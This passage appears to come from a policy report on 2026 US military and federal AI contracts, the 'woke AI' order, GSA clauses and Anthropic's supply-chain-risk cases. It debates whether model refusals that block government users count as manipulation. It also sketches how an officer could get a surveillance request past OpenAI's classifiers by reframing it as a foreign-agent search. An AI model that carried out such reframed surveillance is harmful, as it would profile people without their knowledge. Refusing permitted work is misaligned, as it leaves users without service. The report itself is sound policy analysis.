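- **"Intentionally"** may exclude surveillance that is a foreseeable side effect of another task. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign smuggling network, and it also produces detailed profiles of 500 Americans who called the same phone numbers. The Pentagon could argue that it had not intended to monitor them. The second sentence does not solve this, because it only prohibits "deliberate" tracking.
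- **"Consistent with applicable laws"** could simply reinforce the ban, or it could mean that the ban goes no further than the law does. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favors the second reading, which leaves the government to interpret the limit.

The government might also change the rules the contract refers to. OpenAI said the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) replied that nothing in the published text would prevent such changes. That text gives a date for one directive, on autonomous weapons, but not for "Department policy" or "applicable law". OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the rest of the agreement.

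The only testing duty in the published language comes from the same directive. Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that use AI must go through rigorous testing before the military deploys them. The duty covers the military's systems and does not require OpenAI to test its models for anything else.

OpenAI's main safeguard is technical. It runs the models in the cloud with classifiers, programs that look for forbidden requests, and its own cleared staff help oversee the work. OpenAI argues that running the models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the weapon itself. That seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is less convincing for a system in which a model in a data center picks targets and sends them to a weapon over a network.

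### Google in April, eight companies in May

The Pentagon also made a deal with xAI to run its chatbot Grok on classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

Google followed in April with an amendment to its existing contract. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from a report in The Information that Reuters could not verify. A Reuters story carried by the news site Rappler quotes a passage that gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". A summary by Circlo suggests the agreement also addresses surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Even so, Google would have little power to enforce such limits if the Pentagon said a use was lawful.

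Claw Times, citing The Guardian, names seven of the eight companies in the May agreements for classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. All seven accepted "any lawful use", two months before Hegseth's deadline. Amazon and Microsoft also host models that other companies build, and those developers' contracts with the two cloud companies could still include stricter usage policies.

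| Terms | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Who interprets the limit | Can the developer block a use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's defense usage policy | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic and its partner, and a court if they disagree | No |
| OpenAI, as amended in March | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | Not where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The Pentagon, at least at first | Yes, through its safety stack |
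| Google, as reported in April | Full text not public | Full text not public | The government | No right to veto a lawful use |
| Agreements of May | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | The government | Not public |

Suppose an officer asks Claude to combine purchased phone location records with social media posts and build profiles of 10,000 American protesters. Under Anthropic's policy, this would almost certainly count as mass surveillance, whether or not it was legal. But Anthropic would not see the request, and Claude might well carry it out.

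OpenAI's amended terms also seem to prohibit it, because the officer is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. OpenAI's classifiers might stop the request before the model answered. But if the officer described the project as a search for foreign agents, the Pentagon could argue it was lawful and outside the ban. Tillipman asks which part of the agreement would then prevail, the safety stack or the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the safety stack. Altman sounded less sure when he told employees he hoped having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

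Anthropic therefore had firmer wording but no way to enforce it, while OpenAI accepted looser wording but kept a technical control. A developer would need both firm wording and a technical control to be confident that a limit would hold.

### Should a vendor limit what the military does?

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials in the White House and Congress should decide how the armed forces fight, rather than the unelected executives of an AI company. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as arguing that the military's rules and policies cannot be in the hands of one private company. On this view, the law already limits military AI, and anyone who thinks those limits are too loose should persuade Congress to tighten them.

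There are also practical arguments for the "any lawful use" term. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. An officer facing a missile attack may not have time to call. The Pentagon also wants to be able to swap one model for another, which is harder if each comes with different rules. And terms like "mass surveillance" are vague, so whoever interprets them makes some of the policy.

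Anthropic accepted part of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats it as undisputed, however, that Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

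Hegseth's word "veto" does not describe Anthropic's policy very well. Both sides could read the two limits before the Pentagon used Claude, and Anthropic could not turn it off in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon could also buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and by September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The democratic argument would be much stronger if every frontier developer imposed the same limit, because the companies could then block something that Congress had allowed.

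The developers' case rests on two claims. The first is that some uses need more reliability than today's models have. In his emails to Michael, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's limits came from knowing how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

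The Pentagon could reply that it can judge this for itself, since it and the cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military uses it. But tests can easily miss rare mistakes. A model that makes a fatal error once in 10,000 decisions has about a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 test scenarios without one. A limit based on reliability should still be temporary, since models keep improving. A good compromise would be for the developer to lift it once a model passes a test both sides agreed on in advance.

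The second claim is that the law has not caught up with AI. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Much of people's protection from surveillance has come from the amount of work it takes. An agency may be able to buy location data on millions of Americans, but until recently it could not have hired enough analysts to study each person. A model can do that cheaply. This problem will get worse as models become more capable and reliable.

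The Pentagon's democratic argument is harder to answer here. If the law is out of date, Congress should change it, and a company has no mandate to fill the gap. But a company does not need a mandate to refuse a sale. Anthropic was limiting the use of its own product, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Such a refusal seems legitimate as long as the Pentagon has real alternatives, which it did in 2026.

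### Tillipman's case against rules by contract

Tillipman thinks both sides were arguing about the wrong thing, because the Pentagon and a company should not settle questions like domestic surveillance and lethal targeting in a private deal. Contracts don't get the public debate that statutes do, and the two parties can rewrite them whenever they like.

OpenAI's experience supports her argument. The two sides negotiated the agreement in a few days, and Altman later called it "rushed". They changed the surveillance terms after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter and users organized a boycott, and Altman announced the new wording on social media. The public saw some of the 2025 contract documents only because The Intercept sued for them. Because each company negotiates its own terms, the rules for the same mission could depend on which model an analyst uses.

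One argument for using contracts is speed. OpenAI's terms gained an explicit limit on purchased data within three days, while Gillibrand's June bill on military AI is still not law. A contract can also let a developer run technical controls that block forbidden uses. Tillipman agrees that OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful protection available. But Congress could require such controls by statute, and the Pentagon could not then negotiate them away.

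A more serious objection is that a statute would not stop the government from interpreting its own limits. Officials are also the first to interpret surveillance laws, often in secret. But a statute would allow others besides the vendor to object. Congressional committees and inspectors general can investigate a violation even if the vendor stays silent to protect its chances of another contract. A statute would also apply whichever model the military used, including an open-weight model whose developer had no contract with the Pentagon.

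Her argument is therefore convincing for rules on how the military uses AI. It applies less well to conditions on developers, such as the testing clause, because the government can enforce those itself by withholding payment or switching suppliers. It doesn't depend on a company being brave enough to complain. But the government would have to want such conditions, and in 2026 Hegseth was asking developers for fewer restrictions and faster delivery.

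## Conditions on how a model answers

The federal conditions that come closest to regulating a developer's design choices are those on a model's answers, which are separate from the "any lawful use" term on what the military may do with a model. They apply mainly to routine government work, including the Pentagon's, and largely exempt intelligence and combat systems.

### The order on "woke AI"

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319 in July 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), complains about an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures. The order tells agencies to buy only large language models that developers have built in line with two principles:

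1. Truth-seeking. The model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
2. Ideological neutrality. The model must not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

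The exception at the end makes the neutrality principle much easier to satisfy. The order lets a company comply by disclosing its model's ideological judgments, for example by publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. A developer that told its model to favor gun control could therefore keep the instruction as long as it was disclosed. A developer whose model had picked up the same leaning from its training data by accident would not have acted intentionally.

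Each new contract for a language model must require compliance with both principles. If the company breaks the contract, fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time and loses the contract as a result, it must pay the cost of taking the model out of service, which the order does not cap.

The government defends the order as an ordinary customer would. The order says Washington should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but should not buy one that sacrifices accuracy to an agenda. Refusing to buy a model that falsifies history is reasonable. But DEI is the only dogma the order names, and its definition of DEI includes the incorporation of concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a Labor Department analyst asks why employers call back some applicants less often than others with similar résumés, a truthful answer might well discuss research on unconscious bias,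 and an official could object to that answer under the second principle.

### What vendors must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, had 120 days to explain how to apply the order. It took three weeks longer. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turns the two principles mostly into requests for documents. Agencies must always ask for some of these, and can ask for more if they think a particular use requires it:

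| Level | What agencies must request | What they may also request |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A model, system or data card, which often summarizes training, risks and test scores | Training steps that affect accuracy, results of bias tests, and any training done abroad |
| Instructions and filters | Nothing separate | System prompts, the types of output that filters block, and changes made by a reseller |
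| The product | The acceptable use policy, user guides and a way to report bad answers | Controls for the agency's administrators, and features that show where an answer came from |

Agencies should, where practicable, avoid asking for model weights. But they may ask what a developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. That includes American states, so a federal buyer could ask how a California law had altered a model.

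The guidance applied to new solicitations immediately, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Where practicable, they should add the terms to an existing contract before using an option to extend it. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

OMB also tells agencies to describe these requirements as material to payment. The stated purpose is to make contracts easier to terminate, but the same wording could support a False Claims Act suit, as with the DEI certification.

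National security systems are exempt from the guidance, although OMB encourages agencies to apply its principles to them where practicable. The exemption does not cover the whole Pentagon. The guidance would normally apply to an Army chatbot that drafts personnel memos, but not to a model on a classified network. It therefore does not apply to the classified agreements of 2026.

Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. One of OMB's suggested tests uses pairs of political prompts. A tester might ask a model to defend a Republican tax plan, then a Democratic one, and compare the answers for length, tone and refusals. A company can make its model look more balanced than it is if it chooses the topics and scoring method, though officials who choose them can build their own politics into the test.

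OMB also accepts that an agency may get less information when it buys through a reseller or integrator, because the amount depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

### The General Services Administration's March draft

GSA, which runs the federal purchasing catalog, proposed a much more demanding clause on March 6, 2026 (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). Hegseth had moved to exclude Anthropic from defense work a week earlier. The draft was dated February, so GSA had probably started writing it before the dispute reached that point.

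The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", extending a term very close to Hegseth's to civilian purchasing. It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the company that supplied the AI. The clause would have overridden either company's terms of service where they conflicted with it.

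However, GSA added that a company would not have to retrain its model or change its weights. This matters because a refusal can come from how the developer trained the model, from the system prompt, or from a separate filter that blocks the request before the model answers.

Suppose a government virologist asks how a mutation helps a flu virus spread, and the developer's filter blocks the question. Under the March draft, the developer would probably have had to switch off the filter for that customer. But if the model had learned to refuse, the developer could have cited the sentence about retraining and left the model unchanged. The clause would thus have given developers a reason to move their limits from filters into training, even though filters are easier to adjust for one customer.

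Two other terms would have affected the model more directly. One would have let the government test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, without having to show them to the developer. The other would have given the government ownership of any version customized for it and barred the developer from using that version for anyone else.

### How the clause changed

The license was among the first parts of the draft to draw objections. ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), from an advocacy group that works on AI policy, expressed "grave concern" about the draft and objected specifically to the license. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

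GSA published a new draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft limited the license to the work described in each contract and to the model's commercially available features. A developer could therefore probably keep the refusals its ordinary customers get. The draft also no longer named DEI as a dogma. Before charging a company for decommissioning, the government would have to give written notice of the problem, explain its reasons and let the company fix it.

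The June draft kept the two principles, in wording that Venable says covered the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. Commenters still objected to them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the draft. ACT, a trade group, argued in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that ordinary decisions about training data should not count as ideological, and asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license but said developers of open-weight models could not meet the duties the clause would pass down to them.

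GSA announced the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19, according to Inside Government Contracts. It is a class deviation, so GSA can use it before formal rulemaking and can also rescind it. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the main terms:

- The ban on partisan or ideological judgments is gone. The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively.
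- The government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". It can suspend its use of the model at any time.
- The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, less accurate or less safe.
- If the government ends an order because of a breach, the contractor pays decommissioning costs of up to 25 percent of the order's value. On a $4 million order, that is at most $1 million.

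The clause still overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalog contracts in November. Defense offices can also buy from that catalog, so the clause could apply to some Pentagon purchases. It would not apply to the 2025 frontier AI agreements, which the Pentagon signed itself.

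Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Tillipman greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language with "Hallelujah". She considers the requirement technically and contractually unworkable, but GSA could not drop it entirely while the executive order stands. The clause still lets officials ask how a company tests its model against the principles.

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will that she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a company over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks even the duty to be objective leaves some room for political pressure, but less than the earlier drafts did.

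Their concern is justified, because the government can stop using a model without proving a breach. A company that expects its next order to depend on a vague test may change its model's answers before anyone asks it to. But any customer can stop using a product it dislikes, and the final clause at least limits what the company owes if that happens.

The safety terms have attracted less attention. The seven-day reporting duty covers changes that materially weaken a model's "safety guardrails", so it is one of the few federal contract terms already in force that directly concern the safety of a commercial model. The duty is still much narrower than the testing clause. GSA's tests cover the model an agency uses, not a developer's unreleased models.

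### A viewpoint rule for intelligence agencies

In Section 6602 of the 2026 NDAA, Congress barred intelligence agencies from directing a company to alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint. This restricts the buyer, whereas Executive Order 14319 places a duty of neutrality on the seller. A developer cannot breach Section 6602 but could cite it to refuse such a request.

Section 6602 would give a developer a good reason to say no if an intelligence agency asked it to make its model more skeptical of climate science. The section would help less if the agency wanted the model to answer more questions about explosives, because removing a refusal does not obviously favor a viewpoint.

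### One model or two?

These conditions affect the public when a developer changes the model that everyone uses rather than making a separate version for the government. Developers have mostly handled refusals with separate versions. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refused less when working with classified information. Its commercial models kept their own safeguards. The Pentagon likewise asked OpenAI for a special version that would rarely refuse.

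Civilian agencies are more likely to use the same models as the public. In October 2026, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give agencies 40 percent off usage across Claude models, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). If an agency uses the same model as a bank or a school, a duty to "design" and "train" it for accuracy also applies to the model the public uses.

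There is little public evidence that any developer has changed a general model to meet these conditions. Anthropic published a test of Claude's political even-handedness in November 2025, four months after the executive order, but its announcement did not mention the order. The timing is weak evidence that the order prompted the test, because a company with customers of every political persuasion has other reasons to want a balanced model.

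The conditions also give developers little reason to retrain their models. Leading developers already publish most of the documents that OMB requires and try to make their models accurate. If an agency wants a different tone on political questions, a developer can write a separate system prompt for that agency in an afternoon. The conditions are more likely to lead to extra testing of general models, because a developer that must report harmful changes within seven days has to check each update for them.

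A safety condition could also change only the version of a model sold to the government. If the government required models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, a developer could add a filter to that version and leave the public one unchanged. To protect the public, the government would have to write the condition to cover the underlying model or every product built on it.

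## Exclusion as a penalty: the Anthropic cases

A company that turns down a contract condition normally loses only that contract. Anthropic risked much more when it refused the "any lawful use" term in February 2026. The Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk, which shut it out of other companies' defense work as well as its own, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop all business with it. In August a federal judge in California ruled that these measures were illegal. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a second version of the label, which Hegseth had issued the same day as the first under a different statute.

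### Milder ways to drop a supplier

The Pentagon did not need a special power to stop buying from Anthropic. It can let a contract expire, and it can usually end one early because it no longer wants the service. If it ends one early, it pays for the work done and some of the costs of stopping, but it does not have to show that the company did anything wrong. Other defense contractors can keep using the company's products.

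Debarment is the usual way to exclude a company for misconduct, such as fraud or a serious breach of contract. It applies across the federal government, generally for up to three years. Contractors also may not give a debarred company a subcontract above $45,000 without a compelling reason, unless it is for an off-the-shelf item, under a rule quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Before debarring a company, the government must tell it why it proposes to do so and consider its reply. Merely refusing a contract term would not normally justify debarment.

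### Two statutes on supply chain risk

Congress created a faster route in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The law, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary of Defense keep a risky supplier out of sensitive systems. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

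The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) added a similar power, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, for the heads of federal agencies generally. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out how it works. The two laws look alike, but the differences between them decided much of the litigation:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
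| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the exclusion covers | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons | The agency's contracts for information technology, and subcontracts for its work |
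| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Before the decision, or as soon as practicable afterwards if there is an urgent national security need |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under both laws, the Secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Section 3252 also requires him to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work.

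Either statute can also stop an integrator like Palantir from selling the military a product that contains Claude. Ending only Anthropic's own agreement would not have prevented such sales.

### From the ultimatum to the removal order

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. According to the California court's account, which draws mostly on undisputed evidence, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He did not suggest that its models were unsafe or insecure. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's affiliates, or any other agency. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

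Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Donald Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately, and called the decision final. Some civilian agencies cut off Claude that same day.

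The Pentagon prepared its formal justification afterwards. Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, finished a four-page memo on the risk on March 2. Hegseth signed the determination under Section 3252 on March 3, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) gives the same date for the one under Section 4713.

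In a March 2 memo, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of their contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice that same day.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and told them to write the restriction into current and future contracts. The California court dates this order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to March 6. On March 9, Anthropic sued in both courts.

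### An order with no statute behind it

Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic was the broadest of these measures. Like Part B of the Huawei ban, it covered a contractor's whole business. It went further than Part B, which concerns what contractors use, because "any commercial activity" also includes what they sell. Read literally, the order would have stopped Amazon from renting computers to Anthropic as long as Amazon had Pentagon business.

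The government later conceded that no statute authorized this. Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from work on national security systems, and Section 4713 from work for the agency. Neither gives him power over which chatbot an aircraft maker chooses for its civilian sales team. He would need Congress to pass a law restricting that choice, as it did for Huawei, and could not impose the restriction by announcement.

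Government lawyers therefore asked the California judge, Rita Lin, to treat the sentence as having no legal effect, because Hegseth lacked the authority to issue it. Lin refused. Hegseth had written the sentence without qualification and never withdrawn it, and the government had declined to agree to an injunction against it. Several law firms had already suggested that defense contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

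Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the order quietly, by not choosing contractors that ignored it. Because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, a contractor that lost a bid for this reason would struggle to prove it. An order without legal authority can therefore still change how companies behave.

### The California judgment

On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the presidential directive, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. On August 27 she ruled without a trial for Anthropic on most of its claims. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

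Her First Amendment ruling depended on why the government had acted. Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for measures that would deter an ordinary person from speaking. Much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, Michael gave several reasons why the risk had grown, including that Anthropic had insisted on its terms and had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

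The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without saying so publicly. Lin was not persuaded. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years without recording any supply chain concern, and raised a possible designation only after the dispute became public.

The government had also weakened its own argument. In another filing, it wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures just by accepting the term on February 27. Lin's point is strong, although Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that he would have been satisfied if Anthropic had accepted the term.

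Under *Umbehr*, courts usually weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. Lin held that this balancing did not apply, because a ban on private commerce and a public denunciation go far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the balancing test.

On due process, Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without warning it first. The main concern in the memo had been that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, which the company had no way of doing. The government dropped that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, so Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before hearing from Anthropic.

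### "Sabotage" and the missing steps

Lin also found that Anthropic's conduct did not fit Section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, which is the natural reading of "sabotage" and "subvert" when they describe what an adversary might do. Anthropic had instead told the Pentagon openly which uses it would not accept and offered to help move the work to another supplier.

The government replied that the dispute had destroyed its trust in Anthropic, and that a company it could not trust might sabotage a later model. Lin thought this reasoning would leave the statute with almost no limits. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so only Anthropic's behavior in the dispute set it apart. In her view, asking difficult questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

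The Pentagon had skipped several steps as well:

- Hegseth wrote that milder measures were not reasonably available, but the record contained no analysis of any. One would have been to end the contracts and remove Claude in the ordinary way, with Anthropic's help.
- His letters to six congressional committees, which were identical, did not contain the required discussion of those measures.
- The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote it instead. Michael explained that his office had taken over this task for AI, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

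The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was clearly committed to his decision. Lin rejected this argument because excusing officials from the required analysis when they were determined to act would make the safeguards weakest where they were most needed.

She concluded that the national security explanation was a pretext. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and the government had changed its account of the danger during the lawsuit. The government had also kept negotiating with Anthropic, and by April several agencies were discussing or using the company's new Mythos model.

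Lin canceled the designation under Section 3252 and granted a permanent injunction. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none at all.

The Pentagon's case is stronger than it looks from this record. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander planning an operation does need to know whether the software will work. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, but it does not explain why a housing agency had to switch too.

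### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the case under Section 4713, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So although Lin had blocked the other measures, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude.

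On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the statute.

Lin had focused on whether Anthropic might secretly interfere with Claude. The majority put much more weight on what Anthropic does openly when it trains the model. Anthropic teaches Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a written set of principles. The majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a military operation overseas. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon was therefore unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

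These facts support some doubt about Claude, but less than they seem to. In the one refusal incident Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

The legal result depended on the word "manipulate". The majority read it as requiring no bad motive. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse an order has shaped the model's design to deny the user a function, even if it did so openly and for good reasons.

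The wording partly supports this reading. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and "manipulate" where it has "subvert". A refusal at the wrong moment could also endanger soldiers, whatever the developer's motives. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests Congress had hostile acts in mind. Every manufacturer also decides what its product will not do. A drone maker that caps altitude for safety denies the user a function, but few people would call that a supply chain attack. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate a different kind of threat.

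The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also rejected the due process claim, reasoning that notice after the exclusion was enough because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and then given Anthropic a fair chance to contest it.

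That last holding is hard to reconcile with the same court's decision in *Hesai* five weeks earlier, which required the Pentagon to hear the company first. Section 4713 allows the government to delay notice for an urgent national security reason. But the Pentagon had told Anthropic on February 24 that a designation was coming, so it could presumably have sent its evidence in the days before the designation.

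### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, but that was the majority's position, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

Her questions at the oral argument in May suggest the opposite. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she considered Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach and saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

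Rao's description is accurate, but it applies to every frontier model. If unpredictability is enough to justify the finding, the Pentagon could make the same finding about OpenAI or Google. Anthropic differed from them in that the Pentagon no longer trusted it, mainly because of the disagreement over terms.

### How both rulings can stand

The rulings can coexist because they concern different orders. Lin could not review the exclusion under Section 4713, because only the D.C. Circuit has that power. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the designation under Section 3252, the presidential directive or the ban on commerce. The statutory holdings are also compatible, since a company can be "any person" under one statute without being "an adversary" under the other.

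The constitutional holdings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had responded to the company's refusal of a contract term. Yet Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and Michael's memo supplied much of the reasoning for each. The courts may have differed partly because Lin was also ruling on two angry social media posts, which are much better evidence of retaliation than a procurement document. But she found the Section 3252 designation retaliatory too, so the courts do seem to disagree. Neither has to follow the other, and only the Supreme Court could settle the matter for both.

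The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more than Lin's judgment for the Pentagon's own purchases, because the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under Section 4713 even though it may not do so under Section 3252. Lin's judgment mainly protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and to contractors' private businesses.

Suppose an engineering company works for both the Army and private customers, and uses Claude in three ways:

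- It builds Claude into a planning tool that it sells to the Army. The exclusion under Section 4713 covers this, so it must use another model.
- Its programmers use an ordinary Claude subscription to write software for the Army, and the software itself does not contain Claude. This case is less clear. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation*, government lawyers told Lin that the Section 3252 designation would not prohibit this, but that the Pentagon could ban it separately. The company would have to check what its contract requires, since the Pentagon told its offices to add the restriction to contracts.
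- Its sales staff use Claude for private customers. This remains legal, because no statute lets the Pentagon forbid it.

A cautious company might stop all three. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A large contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove which employees used it for which project, so the exclusion could achieve part of what Hegseth's unlawful order demanded.

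### The rehearing petition and the Ninth Circuit

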